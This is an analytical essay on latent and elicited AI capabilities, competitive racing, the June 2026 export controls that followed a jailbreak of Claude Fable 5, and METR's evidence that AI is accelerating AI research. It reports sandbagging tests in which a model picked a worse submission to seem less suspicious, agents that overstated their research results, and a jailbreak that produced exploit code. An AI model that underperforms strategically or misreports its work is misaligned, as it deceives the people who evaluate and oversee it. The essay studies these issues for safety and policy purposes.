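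Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* predicts that training can easily stop sandbagging in some domains but is very unlikely to prevent it in others. Secret-keeping is a hard case that has already come up in practice. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a hidden side task without giving itself away, and a misaligned model would have an obvious reason to do badly on such a test.

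Anthropic tried many prompts and a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests, but neither significantly raised the score. It did not fine-tune the model on the task because it believed the obvious way to do so would make the model unrealistically good at it. Anthropic therefore could not rule out sandbagging and had to rely on indirect evidence.

The pattern of scores was part of that evidence. Clymer had argued that if a sandbagging model holds back on many tasks, ordinary training is likely to correct it, and if it holds back on only a few, its scores on those will look odd. Mythos Preview's results on the side tasks followed the trend of earlier models, and Anthropic doubted that the model could have matched the trend on purpose. Barkan and colleagues' finding that models misjudge their own success rates also makes a deliberate match seem less likely.

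Other results were less reassuring. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret and at performing an action at a specified low rate. In a separate test of AI research, it had several submissions that all scored unfairly well, and it chose a worse one to appear less suspicious. Anthropic was moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its assessment, but less confident than it had been for previous models.

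Other tasks are hard to test because no human knows the right answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research programme MATS, examines two possible solutions. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no human answers. One version searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its denial.

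Properties other than truth can also produce such a pattern. For example, a liberal may agree with a statement but not with its denial. To see how much this matters, Canavan and colleagues had two Llama 3.1 models judge whether statements were true, using several prompting methods and probes of the models' internal activity. They then made the data more like situations where people would need these methods.

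| Complication | Result |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with one of two solutions to a maths problem | Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods |
| Political statements differ in leaning as well as truth | Nearly all methods followed political leaning more closely than truth |
| At least 99% of the computer commands used for training are safe | Only easy-to-hard training on the larger model ranked malicious commands above safe ones more than 75% of the time |
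| Some questions are matters of political opinion | Methods were about as confident about opinions as about mathematics |

Random guessing would rank the malicious commands correctly 50% of the time. Easy-to-hard training reached 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the study's shorter account, reports that one prompting method marked every politically liberal answer to the opinion questions as correct. Combining methods sometimes helped, but no technique was reliable across all the complications.

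The study shows that a method can work well on familiar questions, then follow the wrong pattern on unfamiliar ones while appearing just as confident. Testers without answers to check against might not notice until the mistake caused harm. The study doesn't show that fine-tuning would fail on tasks beyond human ability, because it did not test fine-tuning, and judging statements is a narrower skill than planning an attack or writing software.

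### Why planted abilities are easier to find

The experiments with hidden abilities succeeded under favourable conditions. The researchers had planted each ability, so they knew what they were looking for, had examples of good performance and could use the password to check how much of it they had recovered. Someone searching for abilities that nobody has ever seen has none of these advantages.

Suppose a developer plants 20 abilities and its testers recover 19. Testing could still miss more than 5% of the hidden abilities that nobody planted. The developer can plant only what someone already knows how to produce and measure, and the abilities most likely to escape testing are those that nobody knows how to produce or measure. As Clymer points out, researchers can check an elicitation method only against a level of performance that they can already observe.

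Planted abilities may also be easier to bring out than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to perform well when given the password, which probably made that performance more accessible than an ability that had never been useful in training. A password is a simple switch, whereas a natural ability may depend on its context in complicated ways. The locked models were also imitating weak models that had themselves learned from good answers, so reinforcement learning often had some successes to build on, while a natural ability might never appear in a model's attempts.

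There is also a difference in what counts as hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Telling a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, while giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability. If $F$ is the set of fine-tuning methods the testers use and $P$ is the set of reasonable prompts, the successful experiments showed that

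$$\max_{m \in F} S(w, m, s) \gtrsim \max_{m \in P} S(w, m, s).$$

Fine-tuning did about as well as the best prompt, or better. This is good evidence for bounding what inputs in deployment might trigger, which is Clymer's purpose. It is much weaker evidence about latent capability, which also includes what the weights could do with better tools, scaffolds and training methods. A test that recovered everything a prompt could get from GPT-4o would probably still have missed the reasoning that further training brought out in o1.

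Abilities that nobody planted would make a fairer test. Testers could take an old model, use only the methods available when it came out, and compare their estimate of its abilities with what people later got from it. GPT-4 Turbo's score on software flaws jumped once researchers gave it a new scaffold and more attempts, which suggests that the error in such estimates could be large. The comparison would use real discoveries, but it could count only the abilities that people have found since. Greenblatt and colleagues propose another approach, in which researchers teach a model several simple behaviours that combine into an ability they never trained directly.

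## Competition: how visible capability affects investment and haste

A latent ability that every test misses could still be dangerous, because an attacker or the system itself might find it later. But it cannot speed up a race until someone has evidence of it. Suppose two models have done equally well on every test and for every customer, but one of them could do twice as much with a scaffold that nobody has thought of. Rivals, investors and governments have the same evidence about both models, so they will treat the two alike.

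Investors and governments respond to what a developer has shown or sold, and to what they infer from it. They can overestimate a model's abilities as well as underestimate them. An investor who remembers how much reasoning training added to GPT-4o may pay for abilities that nobody has elicited yet, and a government may restrict a model over an ability it lacks. Usable capability also matters, because customers pay for what they can get done, and their money helps fund the next model.

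Even an elicited ability has little effect on competition while few people know about it. One example is the method of telling a model to think step by step. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, says several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. The method took a few years to spread beyond small groups such as enthusiasts of AI Dungeon, a text-based game. One critic thinks this delay slowed progress drastically, because companies began training models to reason this way only once the method was well known. Christiano attributes the delay to the fact that few people had access to GPT-3 and the method didn't yet work very well. If he is right, publicity alone would not have brought reasoning models much sooner.

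### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 quickly changed what people outside the field believed about language models. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and said they could recall no consumer internet app growing faster. Early that year, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued about how much ChatGPT had accelerated AI development and why.

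Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers as the score. Habryka thought this training was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. In his view, ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated the effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable.

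Christiano replied that ChatGPT had become popular mainly for other reasons. OpenAI had made it very easy to try and had trained it to talk directly with the public, whereas earlier models were meant for software developers. He thought that training on good examples of conversation would have worked about as well. He added that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. ChatGPT showed them, but they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He therefore thought it unreasonable to count the whole $10 billion as money that AI would not otherwise have received.

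They also disagreed about the technical evidence. Christiano cited comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on examples and the other with human feedback, that suggested a real but modest difference. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, which apparently wasn't trained with human feedback. It behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. Another commenter blamed poor training in general, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that OpenAI's older example-trained model did not. Sydney's behavior partly supports Habryka's view, because a company can't easily sell a chatbot that insults its customers, however well it does on ordinary tests. But nobody in the argument knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

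Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about money than it first seemed. Habryka counted $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and guessed that such an increase could bring highly capable AI forward by one or two weeks. For the release of ChatGPT as a whole, he guessed one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards highly capable general AI.

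Habryka worried even more about the number of competitors. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AI labs and thought their involvement would make regulation harder. Another participant thought it might make regulation easier, because large companies sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and because a sudden shock can make the public more willing to support regulation.

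GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have changed people's minds just as much on its own, ChatGPT brought that change forward by only about that long, which supports Christiano's objection to the $10 billion. But GPT-4 might have made much less of an impression without a free and popular chat product to run in. How a company presents an ability can affect when people notice it, even if the ability has existed for some time.

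If total investment grows exponentially, a one-time increase brings every later milestone forward by the same length of time. Suppose a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion when total investment is $200 billion, and both sums grow by 20% a year. Some people also argue that early investment compounds, and the extra money would grow to over $12 billion in ten years. But it would still be 1% of the total, and investment would still be about 20 days ahead of where it would have been. The gain could widen if growth accelerates, for instance because AI speeds up AI development.

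### What a day of acceleration costs

Faster progress now can mean slower progress later. In 2023 Christiano applied this idea to agents, meaning language models running in scaffolds. Companies were spending billions on training larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot for performance, a small investment could close the resulting overhang. People who improve agents early make the easy discoveries that a much better-funded field would otherwise make later, so that field has less left to find.

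Christiano guessed that each day of acceleration now would return about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as an extra day now. By then, many more people will be working on the risks, they will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones, and governments will be paying more attention. If $r$ is the number of days returned and $v$ is the value of a later day relative to one now, the net value of a day's acceleration is

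$$N = rv - 1.$$

With Christiano's numbers, $N = 0.5 \times 2 - 1 = 0$. The table shows how the result changes with each number.

| Days returned, $r$ | Later day worth the same ($v = 1$) | Worth twice as much ($v = 2$) | Worth four times as much ($v = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Acceleration helps when $v$ is greater than $1/r$. At the top of Christiano's range for $r$, a later day needs to be worth only 11% more than a day now, while at the bottom no value of $v$ is high enough. He thought later days could in many cases be worth much more than twice as much, and he expected several further doublings for policy work, so his reasoning tends to support a positive result for agents.

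This argument doesn't carry over to AI progress in general. Speeding up everything by a day brings dangerous AI exactly a day closer, so the average $r$ across all kinds of progress is zero, with neglected fields above that average and well-funded ones below it. Christiano put $r$ for improvements in computing hardware well below zero. With $r = -0.2$ and $v = 2$, a day of acceleration is equivalent to losing 1.4 days. Companies now spend heavily on agents, so further work on them probably returns less than it did in 2023, though the amount depends on the size of the remaining overhang.

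One critic described a case in which closing an overhang early is plainly harmful. Suppose the overhang is the only remaining barrier to dangerous AI. Closing it a day sooner brings the danger a day sooner, and no later slowdown makes up for the lost time, so $r = 0$. The lost day is also one of the valuable late ones, so the loss is $v$ instead of 1.

At the other extreme, the same critic imagined a button that makes half of the remaining years of research happen at once, then halts research until the ordinary schedule catches up. Dangerous AI arrives on its original date, but people have had much longer to work with capable systems. Here $r = 1$, and pressing the button helps if later days are worth more than present ones.

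According to the critic, closing a real overhang is clearly good only if someone was almost certain to close it anyway and closing it has no other effect on later progress. ChatGPT probably met the first condition, but it failed the second by drawing in money and competitors. Christiano answered this kind of worry by arguing that early spending leaves less room for later growth. He would prefer that training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers could not then scale up so abruptly. He may be right about the pace of progress, but $v$ is high only if developers use the late days to make their systems safer, and a close race gives them a reason not to.

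### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this problem as a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Capability here means a team's ability to build AI, not what an existing model can do. Each team chooses a level of precautions $p$ from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest $c - p$ wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

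A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. $\mu$ reflects how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions, so a team gains little by dropping them when $\mu$ is large.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, not even its own. All teams then choose the same $p$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $pe$ more to it than losing. But disaster also becomes more likely by $\varepsilon$ in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability $1/n$. The gain and the loss balance at

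$$p = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

and the teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team wins, and its precautions depend on its lead $\Delta$ over the runner-up. If the leader takes precautions $p$, the runner-up would have to reduce its precautions to $p - \Delta$ to catch up. Winning would then be worth $p - \Delta$ to the runner-up, while losing is worth $p(1 - e)$. It has no reason to try if $p \le \Delta/e$, so the leader takes precautions of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. With $e = 1$ and a lead of 0.3, the leader has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

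In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take fewer precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas imply for some example values.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Importance of capability $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
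| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing take full precautions, because cutting corners would improve their chances too little to be worth the risk. Once capabilities are public, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the race is closer and the risk of disaster averages 56%. In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing. But if teams already know their own capabilities, making everything public can reduce the risk when enmity is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chances, as in the third row.

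An event like the release of ChatGPT would give the teams in such a race information about capabilities and bring in new teams. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in the table from 0% to 60%, even if nobody learns anything about capabilities. That supports Habryka's concern about the number of competitors.

The model leaves out much of the effect that information has in practice. Capabilities are fixed, so a successful demonstration attracts no investment, and governments do not intervene. The teams make no agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements require. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

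*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models technology races between states. In a more decisive race, a small lead in performance adds more to the chance of victory, and such races are usually more dangerous. When rivals' capabilities are revealed in the model, states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. The danger of disclosure therefore depends partly on how close the rivals are.

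Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state that is behind holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, but may not wait if it is very capable and the rivalry is bitter. Evidence that a hostile state is close behind should therefore worry a leader more than the same evidence about a friendly one. These models explain why states and companies might hurry, but they can't forecast how risky a real race is, because enmity and the payoff from cutting corners are hard to measure.

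### What the US government reacted to in June 2026

Visible capability can also lead a government to restrict a developer. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either product. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both products from everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

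The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns about the models that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

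According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same flaws as in the jailbreak demonstration, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. On that evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no uplift. The government took it far more seriously. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable skill at cyberattacks, so elicited capability alone doesn't explain why it singled out Anthropic.

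Fable 5 stood out for the ability behind its safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small breach could suggest that the public, including foreign attackers, might soon gain access to the rest of that ability. On this reading, the government inferred a large usable capability from a small demonstration. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed none of Mythos 5's distinctive abilities, and that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour.

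The order's scope only partly fits that reading. It also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, even though a hole in Fable 5's safeguards revealed nothing new about that product. And it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Both features suggest concern about the underlying model, regardless of who had access to it. The letter does little to settle the matter because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, it named the two models rather than particular outputs and cited a rule on military intelligence without stating which military uses the models made possible.

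Legal controls can target different notions of capability. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on dangerous outputs, and on any access to the running model. A control on the weights would limit who could try to bring out the model's latent capability, but it would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on access restricts usable capability directly. The government might defend it by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A developer that sells an ability may therefore help competitors copy it, as well as giving them a reason to hurry.

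The best evidence that usable capability mattered is how the dispute ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls. Anthropic reported no change to the model itself. But trust in the company mattered too. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns. By the end of June, the company had also promised the government more access to new models before their release.

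Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure a jailbreak's uplift (how much it lets users do that existing tools don't), how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it requires and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on uplift.

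The government's own standard is less clear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, reported in October that the government had not published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear even which models the framework covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* points out that a threshold based on training compute would miss improvements from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As long as the standard stays secret, developers can't tell whether demonstrating a new ability will attract customers or lead to a ban.

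## AI research: when usable capability produces stronger models

An AI model can speed up AI development without changing what investors or rivals believe, if the company that owns it puts it to work on research. The feedback runs in four steps:

1. A company trains a model and makes it useful to its own researchers, for example by connecting it to internal code and giving it plenty of computing power.
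2. The researchers get more done in the same time.
3. They use what they learn to train the next model, which has abilities that the first never had.
4. The next model is more useful for research than the first, so the following round can go faster still.

The first two steps depend on usable capability, here meaning what the company's own staff can get a model to do. Staff can use the model before its release, without the safeguards that customers face and with far more computing power than most customers could afford. An ability that nobody at the company has managed to bring out does not help the research.

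The third step replaces the first model's weights, $w_1$, with new weights, $w_2$. The next model's new abilities were not latent in $w_1$ in the sense used here, because producing them took another expensive round of training. This feedback raises the limit for the next model, whereas closing an overhang brings a model closer to the limit set by its existing weights.

Outsiders may see neither model while this is happening. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump in progress, with Mythos, and the old pace otherwise. The scores no longer fit that pattern once the unreleased models are included.

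### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent over eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

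METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated how much faster the score had grown since October 2025 than before.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
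| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All the estimates concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track more general ability.

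METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% guess is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

Readers can't check that attribution, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it did so to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outsider would need to judge how strong the feedback is. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible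 interpretations. The published scores are decent evidence that progress sped up, but anyone who accepts that AI was the main cause is relying on METR's judgment.

We have some reasons to rely on it. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

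The redactions may well be justified, since a description of what works at one company is useful to its rivals. Withholding the redacted text from governments is harder to defend, and Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask to see the full report.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

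Her calculation treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, so their growth rates add. Suppose software normally provides a share $q$ of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total growth doubles, software must improve $x$ times as fast, where

$$qx + (1 - q) = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 1 + \frac{1}{q}.$$

Software would have to improve 3 times as fast if it normally provided half the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if it provided two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

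Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and computing power matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. An $x$-fold speed-up therefore requires $x^2$ times as much labour, so a two- to three-fold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's final guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive. She compares this to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside.

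Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but that is weak confirmation. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's figure could also change a lot if computing power matters more or less than labour.

### Writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try

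AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected AI to automate engineering more easily than generating ideas. Coding has indeed changed the most. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that coding agents alone had therefore more than doubled what each researcher got done, assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

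By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Yet METR estimated that the pace of progress had only about doubled. Counting code also overstates the value of some of it. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' fixes that passed a standard automated test.

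Even excellent code has a limited effect on how fast research goes. In a hypothetical ten-week project, writing code takes four weeks, waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of computers takes five, and deciding what to try takes one. Cutting the coding time to zero would still leave six weeks.

| Change | Weeks needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code eight times as fast | 6.5 | 1.5 times |
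| The code takes no time at all | 6 | 1.7 times |
| Better choices halve the experiments and the code for them | 5.5 | 1.8 times |
| Half as many experiments, with code written eight times as fast | 3.75 | 2.7 times |

Good judgment about what to try saves both coding and computing time, so it becomes more valuable once coding is fast. Agents have trained small models on their own, which shows that running experiments is less of an obstacle for AI than it was. But an agent can't make a week-long training run finish in a day without more computers.

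It is harder to establish how much of the judgment in AI research already comes from AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the progress may be smaller than its share of the work, because the work it led may have been the easiest. If that 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast ($1/0.74$). Doubling the speed of research would therefore also require Claude to greatly speed up the work that people led.

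Agents have done less well in tests where they choose their own approach. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results, so a company using such agents would have to spend time checking their work. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

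*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two similar cases. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with METR's findings because the agents worked alone, whereas researchers at Anthropic can choose a direction and leave the rest to Claude. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The feedback can therefore start well before AI can do research by itself, as long as AI is usable at a step that is holding people back. Coding was such a step, but as it takes up less of the researchers' time, further acceleration depends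 more on choosing better experiments or having more computers to run them.

Epoch AI has made a first attempt to track automation at AI companies in detail. It divides a company's work into over sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. These ratings could show which tasks are still slow, which a single percentage can't do.

### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

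Google DeepMind's experience suggests that automating coding needn't speed up AI progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

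In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, so AI could be responsible for much of the current progress even if the pace stays the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. But the October report drew on a measured trend, so it is the better evidence about the period it covers. It doesn't refute METR's finding, since Anthropic may have got more research out of its models than DeepMind had.

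### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Speeding up AI research once is different from speeding it up continually. Suppose each improvement in AI helps researchers make another that is 0.8 times as large. The improvements get smaller, and their total approaches five times the original. If each is instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the improvements keep growing.

It is still uncertain which of these is closer to the truth. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The findings also count against the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour, because progress has already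 roughly doubled in speed.

Computing power could still limit progress later. Some new methods may work only in larger training runs, and those would have to wait for more hardware. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks the acceleration could continue or stall, and the public evidence supports little more than that. He also expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the acceleration then stopped, and he doubts that society could handle that.

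### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. The threshold can therefore apply long before AI fully automates research. In its May review, METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the danger of a large acceleration before full automation.

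Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In August, its public risk report described a speed-up from AI that was significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

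In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document companies file before going public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. It could therefore declare the threshold met without agreeing with Cotra that its current models had already produced the acceleration.

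There is a good reason to let an expectation count. Protections take time to build, and a faster pace leaves less time. If $C$ is a model's measured capability, $v$ the yearly rate of progress, $L$ the years needed to prepare and $D$ the level considered dangerous, preparations should begin when

$$C + vL \ge D.$$

Suppose the dangerous level is 100, the best model scores 85, and protections take six months to prepare. If scores rise by 20 points a year, the best model will score 95 by the time protections started today are ready, so the company can wait a little. If scores rise by 40 points a year, it will score 105, and the company should have started already. A fixed safety buffer that was adequate last year may therefore be too small now if progress has sped up.

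An expectation is also easier to skew than a test result. A company selling shares may want investors to expect rapid progress, while one facing costly new duties has a reason to forecast less. Forecasts made in good faith can also be wrong, especially if they extend a trend in elicited capability and a new method then elicits much more. Developers could make thresholds based on forecasts more credible by stating in advance which evidence and forecasting method they will use, and by letting outside assessors examine unreleased models. They also need to keep observed results as a separate trigger, as Anthropic's policy does, so that a forecast of little acceleration can't delay action once acceleration has begun.

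## Whether eliciting existing abilities is harmless

Outside assessors can judge how close a model is to a dangerous threshold only if they bring out as much of its ability as they can. Companies do much the same for profit when they build a better scaffold or train a finished model further. A short argument concludes that none of this can do harm:

1. The ability is already in the weights.
2. Anyone who could do harm with the ability could bring it out without help.
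3. Eliciting it therefore adds to what people know about the model and does not add to the danger.

Few people would defend the argument in this bare form, but some defend milder versions. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) criticises two of them. One is that a researcher does little damage by making a discovery that others would soon have made. The other is that people should extract as much as possible from existing models, so that an overhang doesn't surprise them later.

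### Abilities that were there and abilities that someone added

Post-training often brings out an ability that is already in the weights, since a few examples can be enough to do so. But much commercial post-training does more than this. xAI's reinforcement learning for Grok 4, for example, used far too much compute to count as bringing out existing abilities.

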